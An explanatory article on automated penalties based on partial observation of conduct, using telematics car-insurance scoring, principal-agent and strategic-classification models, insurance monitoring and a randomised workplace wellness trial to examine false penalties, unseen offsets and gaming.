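# Automated penalties from partial observation of behaviour, and the problem of unseen offsets

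## What an automated penalty sees and what it misses

An automated penalty is a loss that a computer system imposes on someone, or prompts an organisation to impose, because of data about that person's conduct. Car insurers raise premiums based on driving scores. Employers dock pay or dismiss workers over productivity figures, delivery platforms suspend accounts, and government agencies issue debt notices and accuse people of fraud.

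Automated penalty systems nearly always record only some of the conduct and circumstances that matter to the judgement. If the unrecorded part would have counted in a person's favour, the system may penalise someone who did nothing wrong, or who made up for the fault where no sensor was running. People who know about the penalty may also change their behaviour in ways that can move risk from the recorded part of their lives to the unrecorded part.

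Car insurance is a small-scale example of all this. Insurers set prices using telematics, which records driving through a phone app, a plug-in device or the car itself.

### From sensor to appeal

Some drivers, in the hope of a discount, install an insurer's app that monitors their driving through their phone's sensors. According to Consumer Reports' *What You're Giving Up When You Let Your Car Insurer Track You*, State Farm's app collects speed, acceleration, braking, phone use, location and the time of each trip.

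These readings do not directly measure safety. The app counts events in them, and somebody has to choose what counts as an event. The phone app DriveScore flags hard braking at about 0.33 g, a loss of roughly 7 miles per hour in one second, according to DriveScore's *How can I improve my score*. Six large American insurers told Consumer Reports that they set the threshold somewhere between 6 and 10 miles per hour per second. When the magazine's testers braked at different rates on a track in Connecticut, a stop at 6.6 felt like an ordinary halt at a red light with another car behind, and even 11 fell far short of an emergency stop. Nationwide, one of the insurers, replied that a driver needs a higher than average number of such events before the score suffers much. That would resolve the problem if all drivers had to make ordinary stops equally often, but they do not.

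Hard braking is a measurable proxy for the chance of a crash, and there is decent evidence linking the two. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard-braking rates from cars running Google's Android Auto with about ten years of police-reported crashes on stretches of road in California and Virginia. Stretches with more hard braking had more crashes, after adjustment for road type, ramps and lanes. If the model uses natural logarithms, a doubling of the braking rate goes with about 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia and between 1% and 2% more in California. Because the study compares roads, it supports the claim that hard braking marks danger but doesn't show how much of that danger comes from the driver.

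The score then combines the events over some period (the last 365 days for DriveScore) into a single figure, often from 0 to 100. Consumer Reports found that insurers generally would not disclose how much weight each factor carries. The insurer may not hold the raw data either. In September 2026, Carscoops' *Your Insurer's App May Soon Judge Your Driving From Your Phone* described a system from the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions and its partner IMS in which the phone calculates the score and sends on the result, while the raw driving data stays on the device. This protects privacy better, but it seems to make a disputed score harder to check unless the phone keeps a record of the trips behind it.

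The insurer then applies a sliding scale of discounts or a hard cut-off to the score. A low score may lead to a smaller discount, a higher premium or the loss of cover. In the UK, some insurers raise the price mid-policy or cancel cover when scores are low.

The last step is an appeal, if there is one. Many of the insurers in the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) give customers a limited number of days to report, for example, that they were a passenger on a trip. British drivers can also take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms. Its guidance for insurers, *Telematics (black box) vehicle insurance*, lists the evidence it will usually want: trip data, the weight of each driving behaviour in the score, and records of warnings. Where the terms allow cancellation, the ombudsman will usually accept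 it if the customer had a reasonable chance to improve and the data show no fault. These are sensible checks on whether the record is accurate, but they help a driver much less when an accurate record is incomplete.

### Two drivers

Suppose an insurer's score reads only hard braking. Driver A brakes hard often, drives 3,000 miles a year and has 4 crashes per million miles. Driver B brakes gently, drives 15,000 miles a year and has 2 crashes per million miles. (The figures are invented, but they are of a plausible size: on the road types that Li and colleagues studied, average rates ran from about 2 to 8 crashes per million vehicle miles.) The expected number of crashes in a year is the mileage times the rate:

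- Driver A: 3,000 × 4 / 1,000,000 = 0.012
- Driver B: 15,000 × 2 / 1,000,000 = 0.030

The score penalises A, although A's risk over the year is two-fifths of B's. A's low mileage is an unseen offset, meaning conduct or circumstance that the system does not observe and that wholly or partly makes up for the fault it recorded. If the insurer sells cover by the year, A's penalty is a false penalty, meaning one that a fully informed insurer would not have imposed.

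The score correctly measures risk per mile. A is twice as likely as B to crash on any given mile, so an insurer that charged by the mile should charge A double B's rate. But A would have to drive 7,500 miles a year to match B's yearly risk, and the error is in using a per-mile measure to set a yearly price.

Real programmes usually record mileage, so they can avoid this exact mistake. At the app-based insurer HiRoad, the amount driven affects the monthly bill more than anything else, followed by smooth braking, according to the company's *What driving scores does the app have*. But a programme can record mileage without counting it towards the discount. In August 2021, according to Consumer Reports, the programmes at USAA, American Family and Travelers left distance out of their discounts, and Progressive and Allstate counted it in only a handful of states. An insurer may account for declared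 mileage elsewhere in the premium, but if it doesn't, logging every mile does not help a driver like A.

Other omissions are harder to repair. An accelerometer registers the same jolt whether a driver was following too closely or a child ran into the road. Location also affects how often drivers brake hard. Li and colleagues describe a merge in the San Francisco Bay Area where traffic from one freeway crosses traffic leaving another within about 100 metres. The hard-braking rate there is more than 70 times the average for Californian freeways, so a careful commuter who passes through it every day can record more hard braking than a careless driver on empty roads. The distance from a junction matters too. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of eight junctions with traffic lights over four and a half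 years, in which hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. An article in Insurance Journal (2022) urged insurers to add weather, time of day and traffic to the raw events and to let drivers strike out particular trips, but noted that companies with closed systems cannot offer this. Some programmes now also collect forward-collision warnings from newer cars, which helps a little.

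Automated systems mostly cannot measure a driver's attention. Cambridge Mobile Telematics, a large supplier of the technology, concedes in its own research that drivers lose concentration for many reasons and that phone motion is one that can be measured. The systems do not detect a driver distracted by an argument with a passenger. Phone data are also ambiguous because, as Carscoops points out, an unlocked screen does not prove that someone was texting or that the phone's owner was driving.

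Third, a phone often cannot identify who is driving. The British insurer Marmalade warns in *Can a passenger use my phone during the journey* that the technology cannot distinguish a driver holding the phone from a passenger holding it, and advises that nobody in the car should use it. In January 2025 Texas sued Allstate and its subsidiary Arity over driving data that they allegedly gathered through other companies' phone apps. According to Singer (2025), in *AG Watch*, one of the state's complaints is that the phone's owner may have been a passenger, in which case the data would reveal nothing about the owner's driving.

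### Missing context, compensating conduct, moved behaviour

These examples involve gaps that call for different remedies. Sometimes the system lacks context for the act it recorded. For example, the driver braked because of the child, or the supposed driver was in the back seat. In these cases it is unclear whether the person was at fault, and the missing fact is close to the event in time and place, so a better sensor or a question to the person may recover it.

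Compensating behaviour is separate from the behaviour being penalised. Driver A does brake too hard, but may also drive very little, avoid driving at night, or have stopped driving when tired. More detailed braking data won't reveal this, because the relevant facts concern other trips or trips not taken. The system has to observe more of A's behaviour, and the operator has to decide how much more.

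An induced offset is an unseen change in behaviour that the penalty itself causes and that undoes some of the intended gain. Jake Fisher, who runs car testing at Consumer Reports, worries that drivers trying to avoid a hard-braking event will speed up at a yellow light instead of stopping, and the magazine adds that some may roll through stop signs. Their scores would improve even though their driving had become more dangerous. Nationwide disputes this and argues that the incentive is to leave more room ahead. One driver's record, however complete, cannot settle the dispute because it does not show what that driver would have done without the penalty. Settling it requires a comparison with drivers who do not face one.

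Rolling through a stop sign to protect a score is also gaming, which means improving the recorded signal without improving the conduct it stands for. Gaming does not always add danger. For example, a driver who leaves the phone at home on bad days games the score but drives as before.

### Pricing, punishing and judging

How much an offset should matter depends on what the score is for. An insurer that uses the score to price future risk is making a forecast, so an offset matters to the extent that it changes the forecast. Motives and excuses don't count. The ombudsman's published cases include a driver, Farhan, whose score fell because he had to drive at night for work. His reason doesn't make the roads safer at that hour, so for pricing alone the insurer can ignore it. (The ombudsman looked instead at the sale, and felt that the broker had done enough to warn him.) Low mileage counts in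 full because it changes the forecast, even though it isn't a virtue.

Punishment for breaking a rule reverses much of this. Living Economics, a teaching site, defines a price as the cost of doing what is permitted and a sanction as punishment for doing what is forbidden, a contrast the legal scholar Robert Cooter set out in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). Many people treat a parking fine as a price and a drink-driving fine as a sanction. If an insurer cancels a policy because the black box recorded 125 miles per hour, driving only on Sundays is no defence. Compensating conduct elsewhere may soften the punishment, and whether it should do more is disputed, but it does not undo the breach. The context of the act can be decisive, though, for example if somebody else was driving or the system had the wrong speed limit for that road.

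A score can also rate a person as a whole. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a town that rates its residents' trustworthiness from such things as late library books, too little volunteering and rubbish put out on the wrong day, and then withdraws benefits from those who rate badly. The guidelines treat this as prohibited social scoring, but they allow an insurer to raise a premium because telematics shows speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risky driving. The insurer can limit its search for offsets to driving. In the town's case, almost anything a resident does could be an offset, from caring for a parent to paying a neighbour's bills, and the system will have recorded almost none of it. Collecting more data to find these offsets could add to the legal problem, because, as the Future of Privacy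 Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the ban can apply precisely when a score uses data from unrelated parts of life to treat someone badly.

In practice one number often serves several purposes. A driving score may start as a forecast and end as the ground for cancellation, which then counts against the driver with the next insurer. The ombudsman's insistence on warnings and a chance to improve makes more sense for a sanction than for a price. The public also seems to mix these ideas. In a 2019 survey by a Stanford sociologist, cited by Consumer Reports, half of Americans thought it at least somewhat fair for insurers to use hard braking and sharp turning, but fewer than a third thought the same of time of day. The industry defends using time of day by pointing to drowsy driving at night. One reading is that people accept being charged for how they drive, but resent it when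 the charge depends on their working hours.

### Why a lost discount and a surcharge are not quite the same

The way the money is paid also matters a great deal. Families USA's *Wellness Programs* (2012) describes a wellness programme, in which an employer or insurer ties money to health screening, activity or habits. Workers who take part pay $200 a month for health insurance and those who do not pay $250. The employer can charge these same amounts either by setting the price at $200 and adding a $50 surcharge for not joining, or by setting it at $250 and taking $50 off for joining.

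People judge a surcharge more harshly than an equivalent discount. *Perceptions of Fair Prices* (2006) recounts work by Kimes and Wirtz on golf courses, where early tee times are the most popular. Golfers thought it fair to charge the regular price early and 20% less later, but unfair to add a 20% premium for early times, though the review describes the two schemes as identical. The usual explanation, which draws heavily on *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), is that people compare a price with a reference price they feel entitled to, so they see a surcharge as a loss and a missed discount only as a gain they didn't get.

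Lawmakers have sometimes refused to distinguish between a discount and a surcharge. The American statute on wellness programmes, quoted in CMS's *FAQs Part 74*, counts "the absence of a surcharge" as a reward, and the European Commission notes that preferential treatment for some implies worse treatment for others. Insurers rely on the distinction. In 2021, by Consumer Reports' count, six of the ten largest told customers that risky driving would not raise their premiums, whereas Allstate, Geico, Progressive and Travelers could raise them in some states. (A later comparison table, *What driving data do the telematics apps collect?*, lists Allstate among those that do not.) A promise not to raise premiums is useful to a customer who already knows the standard price, but less so if the insurer has first raised that price for everyone and then returns the difference to good scorers. Drivers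 left at the standard price are then paying a surcharge under another name. Maryland's regulator seems to have recognised this, since it asked in a survey whether insurers send notice of an increase when the only cause is a lost discount.

Discounts also affect which drivers agree to be monitored. Nancy Proctor, a substitute teacher near Milwaukee whose round-trip commute is about four miles, asked her State Farm agent how she could pay less, since she drove so little. She disliked the tracking but joined anyway, and soon paid about $20 a month less. She was probably cheap to insure before the app had measured anything. Drivers who agree to monitoring differ beforehand from those who don't (a selection effect), so a lower crash rate among them is not enough by itself to show that monitoring made anyone safer.

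## What economic models predict when only part of conduct is scored

Economists have studied incomplete observation since the 1970s, mostly through contracts. A principal, such as an insurer or employer, wants an agent, such as a driver or worker, to take care but cannot observe how much care the agent takes. The agent is therefore tempted to take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. The principal can tie money to what it does observe, and the models below show when it should do so and how much money to use.

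### Why even a noisy signal can be worth using

The best argument for penalising people on partial data is a theorem in Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). In the model, an agent chooses how much effort to make. Effort and luck produce an outcome, x, which both parties to the contract observe. They may also observe a further signal, y, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström proved that a contract using y can make both parties better off than the best contract without it if and only if y gives some information about effort that x does not. This holds even when y is very noisy.

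Even a noisy y is always worth using if the sum tied to it is small enough. If the best contract that ignores y gains a small bonus for when y looks good and a small penalty for when it looks bad, balanced so that average pay stays the same, the agent has a reason to try a little harder but also bears a little more risk. The incentive grows in proportion to the money at stake, while the burden of the risk grows roughly with its square. A $1 penalty therefore gives a tenth of the incentive of a $10 penalty with about a hundredth of the burden.

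The theory also gives the size of the payments. With a principal who is indifferent to risk, the best pay, s, satisfies:

1/U′(s) = λ + μ·(f_a / f)

U′(s) is what an extra dollar is worth to the agent at pay level s, f is the probability of the observed evidence, and f_a is the rate at which that probability rises with effort. λ and μ are positive constants. Pay therefore rises when more effort makes the observed evidence more likely, and falls when more effort makes it less likely.

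Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks. If the owner could watch him, he would get flat pay of 1/4 and put in effort of 1. If the owner sees only when the machine breaks, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)² for a machine that lasts x, and the repairman puts in effort of 1/2. He gets 1/16 if the machine breaks at once and 1/4 if it lasts the average time, 1/2. Breakdown times in the example follow an exponential distribution, so even when he puts in exactly the intended effort, about 63% of machines break before the average time and he gets less than 1/4.

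Holmström acknowledges in a footnote that the principal knows from the contract what a rational agent will do. The owner has to commit in advance to low pay after an early breakdown, because otherwise the repairman would have no reason to work. Since the owner already knows how a rational repairman will respond to the contract, paying him less does not mean the owner has found that he slacked.

The theorem also applies to information that excuses the agent. In another version of the example, the machine can also fail because of a part outside the repairman's control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays more for the same running time when the repairman was not responsible. By the same reasoning, an insurer that scores hard braking but ignores surrounding traffic wastes an informative signal. Holmström adds that a principal can save money by seeking further information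 only after a bad outcome. An insurer does something similar if it asks for the driver's account only after a flagged trip.

The result assumes that the signal costs nothing, that the agent dislikes risk, and that the two parties agree on the odds, although Holmström relaxes the last assumption and gets nearly the same answer. It also assumes that the contract can take any shape. Holmström warns that an informative signal may not help if the parties restrict themselves to simple forms, such as a straight line or a step. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that economists regard the result as unusually robust and have applied it to insurance and regulation. The first-order approach is a mathematical shortcut in the original proof, which replaces the agent's full choice of effort with a condition on the slope of the agent's expected payoff.

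The assumption that matters most for automated penalties is that effort is a single quantity. The agent can work more or less, but cannot shift effort from one activity to another.

### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, drop that assumption. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests measure. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his career as a journey from narrow models of pay for performance to this broader kind.

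Let t1 be effort on the measured task and t2 effort on the unmeasured one. B(t1, t2) is the value of the work to the principal and C(t1, t2) its cost to the agent. Subscripts mark rates of change:

- B1 and B2 are the value of one more unit of effort on each task.
- C1 and C2 are the cost to the agent of one more unit on each task.
- C11 and C22 are how fast those costs climb as effort on the same task rises.
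- C12 is how much more effort on one task adds to the cost of a further unit on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for time or attention and negative if they help each other.

The principal observes only x = t1 + ε, where ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Pay is αx + β. The incentive, α, is what the agent gains for each extra unit of measured performance, or loses for each unit of shortfall. The agent's dislike of risk is r. The arrangement is then worth αt1 + β − C − ½rα²σ² to the agent and B − αt1 − β to the principal. Added together:

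Joint surplus = B − C − ½rα²σ²

The fixed payment, β, drops out because it only moves money between the two parties. A discount and a surcharge that produce the same final bills are therefore equivalent in this model, although the golfers who resented a premium for early tee times did not consider them equivalent.

The agent keeps adding effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. The measured task pays α and the unmeasured one pays nothing, so:

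C1 = α and C2 = 0

(Effort on the unmeasured task doesn't have to be zero. The model allows for people who do some work willingly, up to the point where it becomes a burden.)

Now suppose the principal raises α so that t1 rises by one unit. This adds C12 to C2, and the agent has to cut t2 by C12/C22 units to bring C2 back to zero. That ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The cut in t2 also makes the measured task a little cheaper, so the rise in α needed to get the extra unit is:

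K = C11 − C12²/C22

The extra unit of t1 is worth B1 and costs the agent α, a net gain of B1 − α. The lost unmeasured effort was worth B2·C12/C22, and cutting it saves the agent nothing at the margin because C2 is zero. Raising α by K also adds rσ²αK to the cost of risk. At the best α these gains and losses balance:

B1 − α − B2·C12/C22 = rσ²Kα

Solving for α gives Holmström and Milgrom's formula:

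α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

Suppose B1 = 10 and C12/C22 = 0.5, so each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of the other kind. If B2 = 8, the numerator is 10 − 4 = 6. If the risk term in the denominator is 0.5, the best incentive is 6/(1 + 0.5) = 4. If B2 = 20, the numerator is 10 − 10 = 0, and the principal should pay nothing for the measured task, even though it is useful. If B2 is above 20, the formula gives a negative incentive, which rewards the agent for doing less of the useful task.

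Better measurement of the same task doesn't change this. Measurement error appears only in the denominator, so a perfect sensor would raise the incentive from 4 to 6 in the first case but leave it at zero in the second. An insurer whose customers respond to a braking penalty by neglecting something more important can't fix the problem with a better accelerometer.

The sign of C12 matters just as much. If doing one task makes the other easier, with C12/C22 at −0.5 and B2 = 8, the numerator rises to 14 and the case for a penalty gets stronger. Consumer Reports and Nationwide in effect disagreed about this sign when they argued over whether drivers would avoid hard braking by speeding up at yellow lights or by leaving more room ahead.

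Holmström and Milgrom also treat an extreme case, a home-repair contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. They assume that effort is interchangeable between the two and that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the contractor's effort away from attention to detail, so the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This may explain why home-repair contracts rarely penalise delay while commercial building contracts, where buyers can specify and check quality, often do. They acknowledge that homeowners' repeated design changes could also explain the difference.

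They cite other patterns that fit the theory. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of extra sales, while managers of company-owned branches of the same chains typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff. The theory explains these correlations after the fact, and they come from the contracts firms chose, not from experiments that varied a penalty.

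The argument is weaker for car insurance than for many jobs, because drivers have other reasons to be careful. A driver who is careless in ways the app doesn't record may still get hurt, pay a deductible and lose a no-claims discount. A warehouse worker whose employer counts only items per hour may have much less reason to maintain quality.

### Changing the score or changing the conduct

Computer scientists have built a parallel theory called strategic classification, in which people change their recorded features to get a better result from a scoring rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, set out the standard version, which they credit to Hardt and colleagues (2016). The operator publishes a rule. Each person gains 1 from passing and loses 1 from failing, and can alter their features at a cost. Because passing is worth 2 more than failing, anyone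 who would otherwise fail alters their features if they can pass at a cost below 2. The operator anticipates this and chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after people have made their changes.

Suppose that drivers who score 70 or more are safe and the rest are not, and that faking one extra point costs 0.1. If the insurer penalises everyone below 70, unsafe drivers with scores above 50 will fake their way up to 70. The insurer can raise the cut-off to 90, which would cost any driver below 70 more to reach than the penalty itself. Only unsafe drivers are then penalised, provided that every safe driver between 70 and 89 also fakes enough points to reach 90. A safe driver who scores 80 and fakes nothing is wrongly penalised, because the cut-off was raised to offset faking.

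Nobody's driving improves in this model. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) lets people respond to a score by really improving, and works out when a score can lead them to do so. In its classroom example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. Each student has a fixed amount of effort and wants the best grade.

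Let s_T and s_W be what a unit of studying contributes to the test and the homework, c_T what a unit of cheating contributes to the test, and c_W what a unit of copying contributes to the homework. To replace one unit of studying without losing marks, the student needs s_T/c_T units of cheating and s_W/c_W units of copying. If these add up to less than 1, the student can swap studying for dishonesty, get the same marks and have effort left over. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks will then make the student study. The teacher can get the student to put all their effort into studying exactly when:

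s_T/c_T + s_W/c_W ≥ 1

For example, suppose studying adds 2 to each mark, while cheating adds 3 to the test mark and copying adds 3 to the other. The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, which is more than 1, so some weighting can make studying the best choice, even though dishonesty raises either mark faster. If marks rise in proportion to effort, the test must count for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the teacher graded on the test alone, students would only cheat, because cheating adds 3 to that mark and studying adds 2. If cheating and copying added 5 each, the sum would be 0.8 and no weighting would make studying the best choice.

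Kleinberg and Raghavan give a general condition for when a score can get people to put effort into an action. They define the action's substitutability as the least total effort, spread over any mix of actions, that would match or beat every recorded feature that one unit of the action produces. If this is below 1, people who respond to the score put no effort into the action under any rule that rewards better features. If it equals 1, some weighted sum of the features makes putting all effort into the action a best response. So an operator who can't get people to put effort into the action with any weighted score can't do it with a more complicated rule that rewards the same features.

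This supports scoring several signals that the same good habit improves, such as braking and following distance. But conduct that affects no recorded feature has a substitutability of zero, because a person can match its effect on the score by doing nothing. Staying home when tired is an example, if the insurer doesn't count mileage. The score gives drivers no incentive to do it, and the effort it takes could go toward raising the score instead.

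A rule can also discourage things that are good for people. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child-welfare risk tool that counts a family's use of public services. Families might avoid food stamps or public housing for fear that the tool will rate them high-risk.

### Unclear rules and uneven noise

The standard models assume that people know the rule, which is rarely true of driving scores. Ghalme and colleagues model what happens when the rule is kept secret, as an operator might do to prevent gaming, and people guess it from the results of others. Even when the guess is nearly right, many people can fail, because those who adapt tend to stop just past where they think the threshold is. Everyone whose result changes for this reason would have passed under an open rule, and some of them deserved to pass. In tests on loan data, secrecy could do more harm to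 people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. Secrecy doesn't always increase the operator's errors, and in some of the paper's examples it reduces them.

Uncertainty about the scoring rule also changes which conduct people improve. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, model people who have only a rough idea of how much each feature counts. These people put effort into features they expect to matter a lot and are fairly sure about, which may not be the ones the operator most wants to improve. If drivers are sure that hard braking counts but unsure whether night driving does, they may work on their braking and keep driving at night. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, let the operator release true but partial information about the rule to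 steer people's responses. Because the operator chooses what to release to improve its own accuracy, it may leave out what people most need to know.

*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) models two groups that learn the rule from their own members and differ in how hard it is for them to improve. An operator can require the rule to give both groups similar reasons to improve in the desired ways, but this usually makes the rule less accurate. In the paper's experiments, the loss of accuracy was largest when the groups already differed in the features that the operator wanted people to improve.

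Noise itself can differ between groups. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, start from a simple rule for when people comply:

cost of complying ≤ stakes × (chance that a complier passes − chance that a non-complier passes)

Suppose the penalty is $300. In one group the system clears 90% of compliers and 30% of non-compliers, so complying reduces the expected penalty by 0.6 × $300 = $180. In another group, whose conduct the system measures badly, it clears 70% of compliers and 50% of non-compliers, so complying reduces the expected penalty by only 0.2 × $300 = $60. Someone who would have to spend $100 to comply will do so in the first group but not in the second. An operator looking only at the results could conclude that the second group is less responsible.

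The operator could restore the incentive by raising the second group's penalty to $900, since 0.2 × 900 = $180. But the system wrongly penalises 30% of that group's compliers, so they would lose an average of $270 each to mistaken penalties, compared with $30 in the first group. Penn and Patty's gentler construction first adds randomness so that error rates are equal in both groups, then adjusts the penalties to offset differences in the cost of complying. They prove that this can equalise both the error rates and the meaning of a pass, but it requires different penalties for the same finding if complying is systematically costlier for one group. They present the construction as proof of what is possible and do not recommend it for any particular use.

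*Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) shows that an operator who wants only to maximise accuracy may do best by rewarding worse signals, which discourages compliance and makes people easier to classify. When almost nobody complies, a system can be right nearly all the time by penalising nearly everyone. The paper also gives conditions on the operator's goals under which the operator would not reward worse signals. If people can cheat as well as comply, the best rule may reward only a middle band of scores. Insurers are unlikely to adopt such a rule on purpose, but the result shows that a system's accuracy on people it has already influenced is not good evidence that its influence was good.

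### A noisy monitor in an insurance market

*Technology improvements in monitoring* (Holzapfel, Peter and Richter, 2022) applies these ideas to insurance. Customers either take care, at some cost, or don't, and a monitor gives each a good or bad signal that may be wrong. Competing insurers offer full cover and charge customers with each signal a premium equal to that group's expected loss. Everyone takes care if the monitor is perfect and the saving is worth the cost, while nobody does if the monitor is useless. The paper proves that with any monitor in between, it is impossible for everyone always to take care.

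If everyone took care, the insurer would know that every bad signal was a mistake. Competition would then force it to charge everyone the same premium, removing the incentive to take care. Holmström's principal avoids this problem by committing to the penalty in advance.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a crash costs $10,000, with a yearly probability of 5% for customers who take care and 10% for those who don't, so the fair premiums are $500 and $1,000. The monitor is right 80% of the time for both kinds of customer. Ignoring risk aversion, the expected saving from taking care is 0.6 times the gap between the two premiums:

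| Share who take care | Premium after good signal | Premium after bad signal | Expected saving from care | Share of bad signals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $600 | $900 | $180 | 20% |
| 90% | $514 | $654 | $84 | 69% |
| 99% | $501 | $519 | $11 | 96% |

If customers value the trouble of taking care at $84, the market can settle where 90% of them take care. At that point, taking care lowers their premiums by $84 on average, so they are indifferent between taking care and not. Most of the customers who pay the higher premium in this outcome took care.

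Holzapfel and colleagues conclude that a more accurate monitor can make customers less careful and worse off, but this looks wrong under their own assumptions. They argue that customers choose the contract that leaves them best off, which is the one with the highest share taking care. In their example that share is 90%, and a monitor that is right 90% of the time would raise it to about 97%. The same holds generally, because better accuracy raises the saving from care at any given share, so the highest share at which customers break even can only go up. The more accurate monitor would reduce care only if the market were stuck at the example's other equilibrium, where 10% of customers take care and the monitor would cut that share to about 3%.

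The published version, *Mitigating moral hazard with usage-based insurance* (Holzapfel, Peter and Richter, 2023), drops the claim from its summary and finds instead that insurers will use an informative monitor only if it is accurate enough. Otherwise, they will offer an ordinary policy that leaves part of the loss with the customer, who then has a reason to take care without a monitor. LMU Munich School of Management's *New Publication in the Journal of Risk and Insurance* (2023) explains that monitoring lets insurers offer fuller cover, but that the risk of misclassification can outweigh this benefit. The result limits Holmström's theorem, under which any informative signal is worth using. The difference probably comes from the paper's simpler model of effort, since Holmström's argument relies on small changes in incentives producing small changes in effort.

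This is one proposed reason why few people buy monitored policies. Snee, writing for the University of Iowa, where Peter teaches, puts the global market share of car monitoring devices at about 5%. He also reports that a German insurer dropped a pilot because its staff could not cope with calls from drivers explaining why they didn't deserve a penalty. Privacy is another possible reason, and it is hard to separate the two explanations using sales figures alone. *Monitoring and Privacy in Automobile Insurance Markets with Moral Hazard* finds that some monitoring is best unless the harm from lost privacy rises too fast as the monitor becomes more precise.

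### The person penalised by mistake

In all these models, a false penalty is bad luck. Holmström and Milgrom count it within the cost of risk, ½rα²σ², and Holmström requires that the contract be at least as good for the agent, on average, as the alternative. People who accept such a contract have agreed to some mistakes and received something in return. This is a reasonable defence of a voluntary discount programme with a fair standard price. It does not apply to people claiming state benefits, who can't take their claim elsewhere, and it applies only weakly to workers with few other job options. If people cannot refuse, the operator doesn't have to pay them for bearing the risk of error, and so has less reason to reduce it.

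The table shows why consent doesn't settle the matter even in insurance. A careful driver with a bad signal pays $654, less than the $1,000 that everyone would pay with full cover and no monitor. An insurer could charge this in good conscience, because it is the average expected loss of the drivers who got that signal. But 69% of those drivers were careful, so the same signal wouldn't justify cancelling a policy for dangerous driving.

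The models also leave out most of the harm that a mistaken accusation does beyond the money lost. Penn and Patty assume that people want a favourable result whether or not it is accurate, and say that the model could include people who value accuracy for its own sake. As it stands, a careful driver and a careless one lose the same amount from the same penalty, and the model omits the time spent contesting it, the insult, and the need to declare it to the next insurer.

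Finally, the measurement error in Holmström and Milgrom's model has a mean of zero, so a person it hurts one month is as likely as anyone else to gain from it the next. Many unseen circumstances instead cause an error in the same direction each time. This happens to the careful commuter who drives through the Bay Area merge every weekday, and collecting more months of braking data would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong score.

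## Randomised trials of wellness programmes and driver feedback

The economic models make assumptions about how people respond to money. Actual responses are hard to measure because most schemes are voluntary, and people who join, such as drivers who accept monitoring, already differ from those who don't.

Random assignment removes those earlier differences, apart from chance ones that shrink as the groups grow. A researcher draws lots to decide who may join, then compares everyone who won the draw with everyone who lost it. Winners who never joined have to stay in the comparison, since dropping them would bring back the differences between people who choose to join and people who don't. Employers also choose whether to offer a programme. In Harvard Gazette's *Workplace wellness programs yield unimpressive results in short term* (2019), the health economist Katherine Baicker points out that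 firms with a programme may already have more health-conscious staff than firms without one.

### The Illinois study

*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, by Jones, Molitor and Reif, describes a randomised trial at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. In the summer of 2016, the researchers invited all 12,459 employees with benefits to take an online survey, and 4,834 completed it. They then randomly assigned 3,300 of them to a group that could join a new wellness programme and 1,534 to a control group that could not. The programme began with a health screening and a questionnaire about habits. Anyone who completed both could then take classes, such as weight management or tai chi, during paid time off.

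Reward amounts were also assigned at random. Employees were offered nothing, $100 or $200 for completing the screening and questionnaire, and either $25 or $75 for each class they completed. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of a Workplace Wellness Program in Illinois*, 47% of those offered nothing completed the screening, compared with 59% of those offered $100 and 63% of those offered $200.

Raising the reward from $100 to $200 was poor value. For every 100 employees, the total cost rises from $5,900 to $12,600, so the employer spends $6,700 more to attract four more people, or about $1,700 each. Of that $6,700, $5,900 goes to people who would have come for $100.

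Employees who completed the programme's screening and questionnaire already differed from invited colleagues who did not. In the year before the programme, their medical bills averaged $1,384 less, though this difference is only marginally significant after allowing for the number of spending measures tested. About 16% of them had run in a local race in the previous three years, against about 7% of the others. But they had also taken slightly more sick leave, and fewer of them worked over 50 hours a week.

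After a year, Jones and colleagues compared everyone invited with the control group on 42 outcomes and found significant differences on two. Invited employees were about 4 percentage points more likely to report ever having had a health screening, and about 6 points more likely to believe that management gave priority to health and safety. The second effect had faded a year later. The programme had no detectable effect on medical spending, sick leave, promotions, gym visits or running, in the first year or over the full 30 months. By then 36% of staff had been promoted and 20% had left, so effects on careers had had time to appear.

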